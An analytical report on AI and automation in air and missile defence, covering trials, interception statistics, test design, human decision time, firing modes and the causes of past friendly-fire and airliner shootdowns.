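The Royal Navy (2021) tested AI during a large exercise off Scotland. A ship's officer called it the first test of AI against live missiles. One program, Startle, monitored the air picture and alerted the crew to possible threats. The other, Sycoiea, helped identify missiles and advised on which weapon to use.

Naval News' *Royal Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* reports that Sycoiea lets a crew identify missile threats faster than even the most experienced operator. A sailor aboard HMS Lancaster said that he identified threats more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The trial is valuable because the software had to work on a ship, with real sensors and a supersonic missile. But a sailor's impression is weaker evidence than recorded decision times with and without the software. A planned firing also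 provides little evidence about false alarms, since the crew expects a missile and organisers keep other traffic away for safety.

### Interception rates in the Iran wars

The wars with Iran tested the defences harder than any exercise could. In the June 2025 war, Israel's military put its interception rate at 90 to 95% at first and about 86% overall, according to Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield*. During the war, Iran switched from large night attacks to smaller daytime waves, firing from more places and at more varied intervals. The fall in the rate may therefore reflect Iran's tactics as much as Israel's technology.

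In the 2026 war, US, Israeli and Arab defences intercepted more than 90% of Iranian missiles and drones, according to *The Eroding Shield* by JINSA, a US think tank that promotes military cooperation with Israel. Israel's own figure for missiles was about 92% as of 27 March. Defence analyst Federico Borsari said in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* that the defences had done well, but that Israel had released too little data for a confident assessment.

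An interception rate depends on what the military counts. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles, of which 20 are heading for open ground. The crew ignores those, fires at the other 80 and stops 72. The military could truthfully say that it stopped 90% of the missiles it fired at, that it stopped 72% of all the missiles, or that 92% of them hit nothing important. A missile counted as intercepted can still cause damage. JINSA reports that more than half of the missiles fired at Israel carried cluster munitions, which can scatter over a wide area even after an interception.

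The interception rate also changes with the mix of weapons. JINSA found that drones were harder to stop than missiles and caused more than twice as many hits. If a defence stops 95% of missiles and 85% of drones, its overall rate is 90% when the enemy fires equal numbers of each. If drones make up 80% of the attack, the overall rate falls to 87%, even though the defence still stops the same share of each weapon.

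Even a perfectly measured interception rate would not isolate the effect of AI, because many other things helped. JINSA credits years of preparation, extra THAAD and Patriot batteries, 200 additional fighter aircraft and warning shared between more than a dozen US partners. US and Israeli strikes also reduced Iran's ability to launch. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* (2026), which summarises a CSIS report, describes a sharp fall in Iranian launches while Gulf interception rates stayed high. Smaller attacks are easier to stop because defenders have more interceptors and time for each threat. Iran's strikes on radars, however, made interception harder.

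Estimating AI's contribution requires knowing how the same defence would have performed without it, which nobody can observe after a war. It is also unclear which batteries used machine learning, or for which tasks. Patriot and Aegis had fixed-rule automation long before these wars, so a fast engagement does not show that a learned model was used.

### How many interceptors the defences used

The high rates used up a large share of US interceptors. Stock levels are classified, so CSIS analysts estimate them from budget documents, past purchases and reports of use, as Fox News explains.

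| CSIS estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Used by April 2026 | 1,060 to 1,430 | At least 53%, and possibly 290 of 360 |
| Left in late July 2026 | 759 to 827, about a third of the prewar stock | 234 to 278, from 452 |

Estimates of how many THAAD interceptors remain are uncertain. In April, CSIS thought that as few as 70 might remain (Responsible Statecraft), but in July it estimated at least 234, although fighting had resumed (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Much of the change comes from a higher estimate of the prewar stock, 452 instead of 360. Anyone who used these totals to calculate how many interceptors AI had saved could easily mistake a revised estimate for a real saving.

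The shortage makes the claim about saving interceptors important. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks when deciding what to intercept. Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to return to prewar levels, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. If software had cut Patriot use by 10%, it would have saved roughly 110 to 140 interceptors by April.

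But the totals don't show whether anything like that happened. A defence can reach a high interception rate by firing more interceptors at each missile. If each shot has an independent 0.7 chance of success, firing three instead of two raises the rate from 91% to 97%. To find out whether software saved interceptors, analysts would need to know how many the crews fired at each threat, how many they would have fired without it, and whether the savings let more threats through.

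### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would put crews through the same simulated attacks with and without AI. Crews working without AI should have the best ordinary software available, because beating a crew that relies on phone calls and hand calculations would mostly show the value of a computer network. Different crews would face the attacks in different orders, so that practice didn't favour either setup. An independent team would design the attacks and keep them secret from the developers. Some attacks should include decoys, jamming, missing radars and weapons absent from the training data.

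The simulated sky should also contain airliners and friendly fighters and drones, including some friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment has failed. Without them, software that fires at everything could get an excellent score. The testers would need to record every shot at something the defence should have left alone, even if the shot missed.

Each claim needs its own measurement:

| Claim | What to measure |
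|---|---|
| Quicker decisions | Time from first detection to a correct decision |
| More threats at once | Damage as the attack grows, with the same interceptors |
| Fewer false alarms | False alarms at the same rate of missed detections |
| Fewer interceptors | Interceptors fired for the same level of damage |
| Smaller crews | All of these with fewer people, including remote staff |

The testers could separate the effect of AI from the effect of crew size by testing a full crew and a small crew, each with and without the software. The small crew with AI might match the full crew without it. The full crew with AI might do better still, and then the military would have to choose between cutting crew size and improving the defence.

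Recordings of real attacks would make the test more realistic. Testers can replay radar data to check whether software detects and identifies objects correctly. But if the software fires at a different target from the one the crew chose, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Testers need a simulator for that, and a few live firings could check whether the simulator is accurate. The military could also run the software silently beside a working crew and record what it would have recommended. That would reveal false alarms in ordinary traffic without putting any aircraft at risk.

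By a standard calculation, testers would need to test the defence against about 430 independent threats with AI and another 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 95%. Using the same attacks in both conditions could reduce that number. But threats in one raid aren't independent, since a single bad track or failed radar can affect many of them, so the test would need many separate raids.

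Showing that wrongful engagements are rare takes many trials. If a defence handles 300 friendly and civilian aircraft without firing at any, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the defence would have to handle about 30,000 aircraft without firing at any. Testers should set the acceptable rate before the test, so that nobody relaxes it afterwards because the interception score was good.

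## What happens to human judgement when engagements get faster?

Faster software could give a crew more time to think before it fires, or it could lead commanders to expect the shot sooner. Earlier warning usually adds far more time than faster processing, but against a very fast missile, a few seconds may determine whether a person can take part at all. The record of Patriot and Aegis suggests that choosing an operating mode that involves a person does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement.

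### How many seconds a crew has

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. At 280 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 99 seconds. An interceptor that averages 900 metres per second takes almost six seconds to fly 5 km. To hit the missile at least that far from the ship, the crew must launch within about 75 seconds of detection.

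If routine work, such as confirming the track and passing it between consoles, takes 30 seconds, the crew has 45 seconds left to judge whether the target is hostile. Software that cut the routine work to 10 seconds would give them 65 seconds.

| Situation | Time until last useful launch | Left for judgement after 30 s of routine work | Left after 10 s of routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar, missile at 280 m/s | 75 s | 45 s | 65 s |
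| Warning at 100 km, same missile | 334 s | 304 s | 324 s |
| Ship's radar, missile at 900 m/s | 20 s | None | 10 s |

Faster processing gives the crew 20 more seconds, while a warning when the missile is 100 km away, or 357 seconds from impact, gives them almost 260 more seconds. That warning could come from a radar on a helicopter about 490 metres up. Even if the ship could not guide an interceptor to a target below its own horizon, the crew could use the extra four minutes to identify the target.

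The old routine takes longer than the time available to fire at the faster missile. Quicker software makes the shot possible and leaves a person 10 seconds to consider it. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a captain in the Red Sea has about nine to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an anti-ship ballistic missile, according to TWZ's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*. CBS News reports that crews also often have only seconds to choose the weapon.

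Some delays have nothing to do with human judgement. An attendee at the 2025 Golden Dome industry day told Defense One that the US armed services still coordinate much of their missile defence by hand, and the Pentagon's slides listed slow communications as a problem. Better links could shorten those delays without changing who decides to fire.

### What a person can still do in each mode

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which offer similar levels of automation.

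| Level | Patriot | Aegis | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | A person labels each track | A person labels each track | Decide on the label and the shot |
| Automatic identification | Software labels tracks | Software can send IFF queries, label tracks and delete suspected false ones | Question the label, and order or withhold the shot |
| Semi-automatic firing | Software selects and ranks threats | Software selects threats and alerts the crew | Order or withhold the shot |
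| Automatic firing | Software fires at threats that meet set conditions | Software fires at threats that meet set conditions | Halt the engagement |

Aegis crews can switch on the three identification functions separately. One of them deletes tracks. Once a track is off the screen, the crew can no longer question a wrong label, so this function carries a risk even though it may look like the most harmless of the three.

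The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In the example with the slower missile, a crew that fires 30 seconds after detection then has about 16 seconds to abort, while a crew that fires at the last useful moment has fewer than six.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, among aircraft that its software can mistake for missiles. He also objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving crews few chances to influence what the software does next.

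In 2003 commanders in Iraq improvised a point for human judgement by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave them a second look at each target, but it also meant that "bring your launchers to ready" was now an order to fire. One officer did not realise this before a friendly-fire shootdown.

The two services have used these modes differently. The Army first instructed Patriot crews in the 1980s not to use automatic mode, but by 2002 it had made that mode the default in its official guidance. The Navy has preferred human decisions, and several sailors may help identify a track even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode doesn't guarantee a careful decision. Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of the 2003 incidents, a Patriot operator approved a shot at a wrongly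 identified track.

### Who gets the time saved

Faster processing saves 20 seconds against the slower missile. The crew could use that time for identification, for example by repeating the IFF query, calling the aircraft by radio or asking another ship what it has detected.

The crew could also use the time saved to keep a second shot available. If checking the result of the first shot takes five seconds, the crew must fire it within about 61 seconds of detection to have time for another. That is 14 seconds before the last useful launch, so keeping the second shot available uses most of the time saved and leaves six seconds for identification.

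Commanders could instead take away the added time by setting a shorter deadline or giving each person more tracks. If three missiles appeared together and one officer had to judge them all, the 65 seconds available after the upgrade would allow about 22 for each, compared with 45 for a single missile before it. The enemy can also remove 55 seconds by switching to the faster missile.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe how AI's speed can fail to help the people using it because they have to check its output. Even if a nuclear warning system is highly accurate on average, a leader can't tell from that whether a particular alert is a rare false alarm, and checking may take as long as the software saved. The problem is worse if checking requires understanding why a learned model gave its answer. If a different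 kind of radar can quickly confirm the missile, leaders may keep much of the time saved.

Commanders can also speed up the work. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports on Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, in which unnamed sources said the number of targets produced rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. This evidence may not apply to air defence, because the attacker determines when missiles arrive. But commanders still choose how many people are on watch and how many tracks each one handles.

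A speaker in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* claims that missile defence gives the US president time to decide how to respond. That is plausible if the president trusts the interceptors, although most of the extra time would come from the interceptors rather than the software. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) warns of the opposite effect, in which a faster warning pressures leaders to act before they understand what it means.

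Console records could show how crews use the time that the software saves. A military would need the times of the first detection, the software's recommendation, each check by the crew and the order to fire, from before and after it introduced the software. If crews fired 20 seconds sooner and made no more checks, the saved time went to a shorter deadline. If they fired as late as before but made more IFF queries and radio calls, it went to identification. A rise in second shots after a miss would show that it went to firing again. The records would also need to include the number of tracks per person, because a crew with twice as many tracks could make more checks in total but fewer on each one.

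Extra checks may not improve decisions, so trainers should insert some wrong AI recommendations into exercises. If crews given more time accept as many of these as before, the extra time isn't improving their decisions.

### Why let software fire by itself

Large attacks were the original reason for automating air defence. The US Navy began the work after the mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and fear of an atomic air attack sped it up, according to CNAS (2021). Large attacks are still a strong argument for automation. If twelve missiles reached the ship's horizon together and one officer needed 10 seconds to approve each shot, the officer could approve only seven before the last useful launch. The other five missiles would get through unless a close-range weapon stopped them.

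Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot but accepts automatic firing against a mass ballistic missile attack. He thinks people who insisted on approving each step could be overwhelmed. He also thinks a crew can trust the machine too little as well as too much.

A very short warning can justify automatic firing even against one missile. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre Humans Out of the Loop*, Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, says that some threats arrive too fast for a person to start the response. But he sees a big difference between a ship's defences, which a supervisor can switch off, and an unsupervised robot that hunts for targets. He compares the robot to an Aegis ship whose crew set it to fire automatically, pointed it at enemy territory and left.

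Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025).

The moral case is also easier when the target is a missile or drone, because shooting it down kills no crew, although debris can still kill people below. But the software may mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile or drone, and then the argument fails.

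### Why keep a person in the decision

In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries could have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks. Aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same period, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate can be too high. Software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

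The actual record was similar. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, of which nine destroyed missiles and two hit friendly aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in most detector tests. But those two errors were 18% of the engagements. Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate among aircraft that did was probably higher.

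A wrong shot is irreversible once the interceptor hits. A crew that holds fire can still change its mind, but only until it is too late for a launch to stop the threat. After that, holding fire is irreversible too, and people on the ship may die because of it. Waiting is therefore most valuable while there is still time to learn something, which is another reason to prefer earlier warning.

A person may also approve the shot without really reviewing it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that time pressure and over-trust turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exempt time-critical defensive systems, so much of missile defence would fall outside it.

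Five seconds may also be too short, because a minimum delay helps only if the operator can learn something useful before it ends. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that a Patriot operator in one of the 2003 shootdowns had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and describes the operator as in effect a witness. Some of that time passed after launch, so the operator may have had about five seconds or less to decide.

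The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot move towards keeping a person in the loop. It also recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with events they hadn't been briefed on. The first recommendation depends on the second because, in Hawley's view, any automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

### Can people exercise judgement in advance?

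Supporters of automatic firing can reply that people still make the decision, only earlier. An Aegis crew enters conditions that control what the software does. Officers can discuss those conditions with lawyers and pilots, test them in a simulator and correct them, none of which they could do in 20 seconds.

This argument is good when the conditions are narrow. Suppose a crew authorises automatic fire at anything within 28 km that flies straight at the ship, below 50 metres, at more than 250 metres per second, without a valid IFF reply. An airliner in normal flight would never meet these conditions, but a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken IFF set could. The officers could foresee that case and ban low approaches from that direction, which would be a real judgement made in advance.

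The argument is weaker for unforeseen cases. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Patriot also applies those rules to sensor data, which may be wrong. A commander may sensibly decide in advance to fire at every ballistic missile, but that decision doesn't cover false missile tracks caused by radar interference, like the one Patriot reported before one of the 2003 shootdowns.

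A setting can also become outdated. One that suits the first night of a war, when missiles are the main danger, may be reckless a week later, when many friendly aircraft are flying. Someone should be responsible for reviewing the setting whenever air traffic changes, and it should expire if nobody renews it.

A learned model makes it harder to judge in advance what the system will fire at. With fixed rules, an engineer can in principle work out which inputs would cause it to fire. If the rule is "fire when the model says missile", the officers who approve it can't list the objects that would trigger a shot. They could reduce the risk of mistaken shots by adding fixed conditions on height, speed and area that the model cannot override.

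### Different modes for different threats

Using one firing mode for every threat works badly, because automatic mode endangers aircraft, while requiring distant approval for every shot can leave a defence useless against missiles. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first. The units made no further launches in that campaign, and fortunately they faced no more ballistic missiles.

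A simple calculation shows why the mode should depend on the threat. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, M the harm that a shot would be expected to prevent if it is, and W the harm that the shot would do if it isn't. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when

p > W/(W + M).

If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire when p is above 50%. If a wrong shot would be nine times as bad, the crew should fire only when p is above 90%. The calculation ignores the value of waiting for more information, so it applies only when time has run out.

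A wrong shot at a track high above the atmosphere would probably waste little more than an interceptor, so automatic mode is easier to justify there. A low track at 180 km/h could be an attack drone, a helicopter or a light aircraft, but it would take about nine minutes to cover 28 km, which is usually enough time for a person to check. For the sea-skimming missile, the ship could start in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic only for the last few seconds in which a launch would still be useful, and only inside a sector that friendly pilots know to avoid.

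The mode can also vary by type of response. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can recommend actions to the crew or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam the threat and release decoys or chaff (strips that confuse radar). A ship could let the software release chaff immediately but still require a person to order a missile launch. Chaff released by mistake would do little harm to an airliner, though it might reveal the ship's position.

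All of this depends on correct identification. In 2003 Patriot had an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When interference created the false missile track, the interceptor found no missile, homed in on a nearby US Navy fighter and destroyed it, so W was much larger than it had appeared from the track. The probability p can also be wrong. In the radar tests off Yantai, the detectors' confidence stayed high in conditions where they made many mistakes.

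Requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm the track before automatic fire would guard against some of these errors. Mixed modes also give the crew more to remember, so each console should show which launchers will fire without an order. When sensors disagree, the system could switch to semi-automatic mode. Against the 900 m/s missile, however, the ship could lose its only shot in the time this takes.

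## What do past shootdowns and missed warnings show?

Air defence crews have shot down airliners and friendly fighters after misreading good data, trusting bad data or missing a message from someone with better information. Investigators usually found several of these failures in the same case. As far as the published findings show, the software followed fixed rules, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate for machine learning, but they show which sensor, link and crew failures a learned model would have to handle.

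### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the Stark, a year earlier.

Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty later examined recorded data from the ship's Aegis system. The airliner had climbed steadily and answered the IFF query with a civilian code. But the crew reported a fighter that was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of a possible threat. The ship's radio warnings went unanswered, and the crew fired two missiles on his order.

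Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. This slightly overstates what the system did, because military aircraft can send the same type of code and people still had to decide what it meant. One sailor also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he might have left his IFF equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas airport, which the military also used, and picked up a different aircraft on the ground.

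The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The screens showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to compare readings during a battle. Later analysts suggested that someone had entered the airliner's old track number and got the wrong aircraft's altitude. The ships' shared network had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a US aircraft that was descending far away. If the analysts are right, the radar data were correct, but the design of the system made them easy to misread.

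Fogarty blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. He concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft harmless.

The radio warnings were a poor safeguard because the airliner's pilots may not have realised that the calls were meant for them, and the cruiser had no equipment for listening to ordinary air traffic control channels. Better software could have helped with the altitude without using AI, since subtracting one reading from the next would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

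### Patriot in 2003

In March 2003 a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. Patriot's software had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's operators queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They believed a missile was heading towards them, and after about a minute they fired in self-defence.

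The British board of inquiry found faults with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. It thought an electrical failure had probably stopped the Tornado's IFF from working. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not check the track against the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it continued along its route.

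The crew had followed their training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system. This is the clearest case of over-trust, but the system's label, the lack of an IFF response and the direction of flight all suggested a missile. Even a more sceptical crew would have needed some way to check whether it was one.

In a second incident, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody died. In April, interference produced a false missile track, and an officer readied the launchers without meaning to fire. A Patriot battery then shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

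In 2005 the Defense Science Board published a review of Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that batteries had too little information from other units. The board also criticised Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

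According to Kahn and colleagues, the board compared the shootdowns to Swiss cheese, a common model in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of protection line up. Suppose a battery has three independent checks on a wrong label: IFF, tracks from neighbouring units and a call to headquarters. If each check misses the error one time in 20, all three will miss it one time in 8,000. Without a working link to other units, the battery has only IFF, and the error gets through one time in 20, so one missing piece of equipment makes the accident 400 times as likely.

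### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

Iran's accident investigators said that the crew of a Russian-made Tor missile system had moved it and failed to realign it with north, leaving it more than 100 degrees off. The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest, away from the airport. The operator's screen showed it to the southwest, flying northeast towards Tehran. The radar had detected a real aircraft and the computer had processed the echoes correctly, but the misalignment rotated everything on the screen by the same angle.

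According to the investigators, the operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message never got through. The rules required him to hold fire unless he had approval. He mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and fired less than a minute after detecting it, then again about 30 seconds later.

A Canadian government team published its own analysis in 2021. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for a series of failures, including leaving the airspace open. It also complained that Iran had provided little evidence for its account. The misalignment is Iran's explanation, and outsiders have not been able to check it fully.

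If the explanation is right, the fault was easy to find before the shot. Other airliners had left the same airport earlier that morning, and comparing any one's position with air traffic control's data would have revealed the fault. A simple rule could have blocked the launcher until someone had made this comparison.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation.

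The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the group of ships, sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, and its captain decided to fire.

Unlike the Vincennes, the Gettysburg had poor data. Its IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old replies, leaving out encrypted military replies or failing to match replies with tracks shared between ships. Link 16, the radio network that carries tracks and aircraft's reports of their own positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding hours and days. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

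The people on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working. A missing reply is evidence that a track is hostile only if the equipment could have received one. Suppose a crew thinks a track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and friendly jets normally fail to answer 5% of the time. If no reply comes, the chance that the track is a missile rises to about 95%. But if the ship's own equipment has failed, no reply would be received from either, so the chance stays at 50%, while a crew unaware of the failure would still put it at about 95%.

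Some people realised that something was wrong, but the investigation found that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the pilots conflicting information. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. It had rejoined three days before the shootdown and had not helped plan the air strikes of 21 December.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that others on the cruiser did not challenge the decision strongly enough. The summary doesn't mention the IFF or data link faults. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives these faults more weight and describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

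The full investigation found both people and equipment at fault. It found that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, but that action at several levels could have prevented it. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. Repairing the equipment alone would not have made the crew hear the calls to stop. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ, and started 15 training initiatives.

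### The drone that nobody detected

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Soldiers at the port had sheltered in bunkers since an alarm at 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced that it was safe to come out, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later.

The Army's report, which journalists obtained in December 2026, states that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone, and no alarm sounded. Nobody ordered a shot because nobody knew the drone was there. Soldiers heard an unfamiliar noise for about ten seconds before the explosion, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, a copy of an ABC News report.

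Investigators identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed drone, according to an official quoted in Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. US forces had rarely encountered this version, which flies faster than the usual propeller-driven one. It also dived vertically, which may have made it harder to tell where it had come from, according to Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*. Many search radars have poor coverage directly overhead. The Army's detailed explanation is in a separate classified report, according to Fakti.bg's *US Air Defenses Failed to Detect Iranian Drone*, which relays the Washington Post.

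Public evidence therefore cannot establish whether AI would have helped. Better software could not have found the drone if the radars received no echo, but a learned detector might have kept a weak echo that the existing software rejected as clutter. The detector would have needed suitable training examples, perhaps from Ukraine, where Russia uses jet-powered Shaheds.

The port may have had no air defences. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Straits Times, reports that one soldier told investigators he knew of none there. It adds that the only US air defence support came from a Patriot system near another base, and that the system was poorly suited to stopping drones. The Army says it made "every effort" to protect the soldiers and that all US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones.

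IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* cites a Stars and Stripes report that the unit had asked for more drone protection in the week before the attack and never received it. A soldier told investigators that the Army's regional command had said counter-drone equipment there "was not a priority". Earlier, in January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, after the same command had turned down a request for more air defences, according to KJLH.

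The report recommended no disciplinary action, but the official quoted by Arab News said that investigators had set out to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry. The lack of disciplinary recommendations is therefore weak evidence that commanders made sound decisions.

A warning could have saved lives even without a weapon able to stop the drone, because the soldiers had bunkers nearby. Instead, the announcement that it was safe led soldiers to take off their helmets and return to a building with little protection from above. A clear radar screen is good evidence that there is no threat only if the radar would have detected one. The same problem arose with IFF on the Gettysburg, although there the crew took the lack of a signal as a sign of danger.

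### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

About 21 hours after the attack on Port Shuaiba, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake during an Iranian attack. It did not specify the type of weapon used.

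Within days, press reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident, who said a missile fired from the ground was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal then reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ repeated this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it. The Journal's sources were three people who knew of the initial findings, which can change during an investigation.

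Neither the United States nor Kuwait appears to have published a final explanation. CBS News' June report, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, also relies on unnamed sources. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed the jets as friendly-fire losses. That supports friendly fire as the cause but does not establish who fired or why.

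It isn't known whether a Kuwaiti pilot fired, what that pilot saw if so, or whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (The Daily Beast, 2026) cites a source who said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar picked up the US jets flying towards them. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even a silent IFF would not have justified shooting, because pilots should then identify the other aircraft by sight and look for hostile behaviour.

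New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) links the shootdown to AI but gives no evidence that AI was involved. It treats a Patriot missile as the most likely cause, although other reporting had already moved away from that theory. Even if a Patriot was responsible, that would not show that a learned model had chosen the target. The article acknowledges that the cause might have been software, human error or both.

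If the reports about the fighter are right, AI is a less likely explanation for the shot itself. Kuwait bought its F/A-18s in the early 1990s, and the pilot would have launched the missiles. The former US pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. These missiles home in on a hot engine, whether the aircraft is friendly or not.

AI could still have been involved earlier, for example if software on the ground had labelled the US jets hostile and a controller had passed the label on to the pilot. There is no published report of this. Investigators could check the recorded tracks to see when the F-15Es were first labelled hostile, and whether a person or a program assigned the label.

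### How the causes compare

| Case | Machine error | Human misreading | Over-trust | Failed communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Radar data correct, display hard to read | Crew reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter | No, the crew misread correct data | Airliner did not answer radio warnings |
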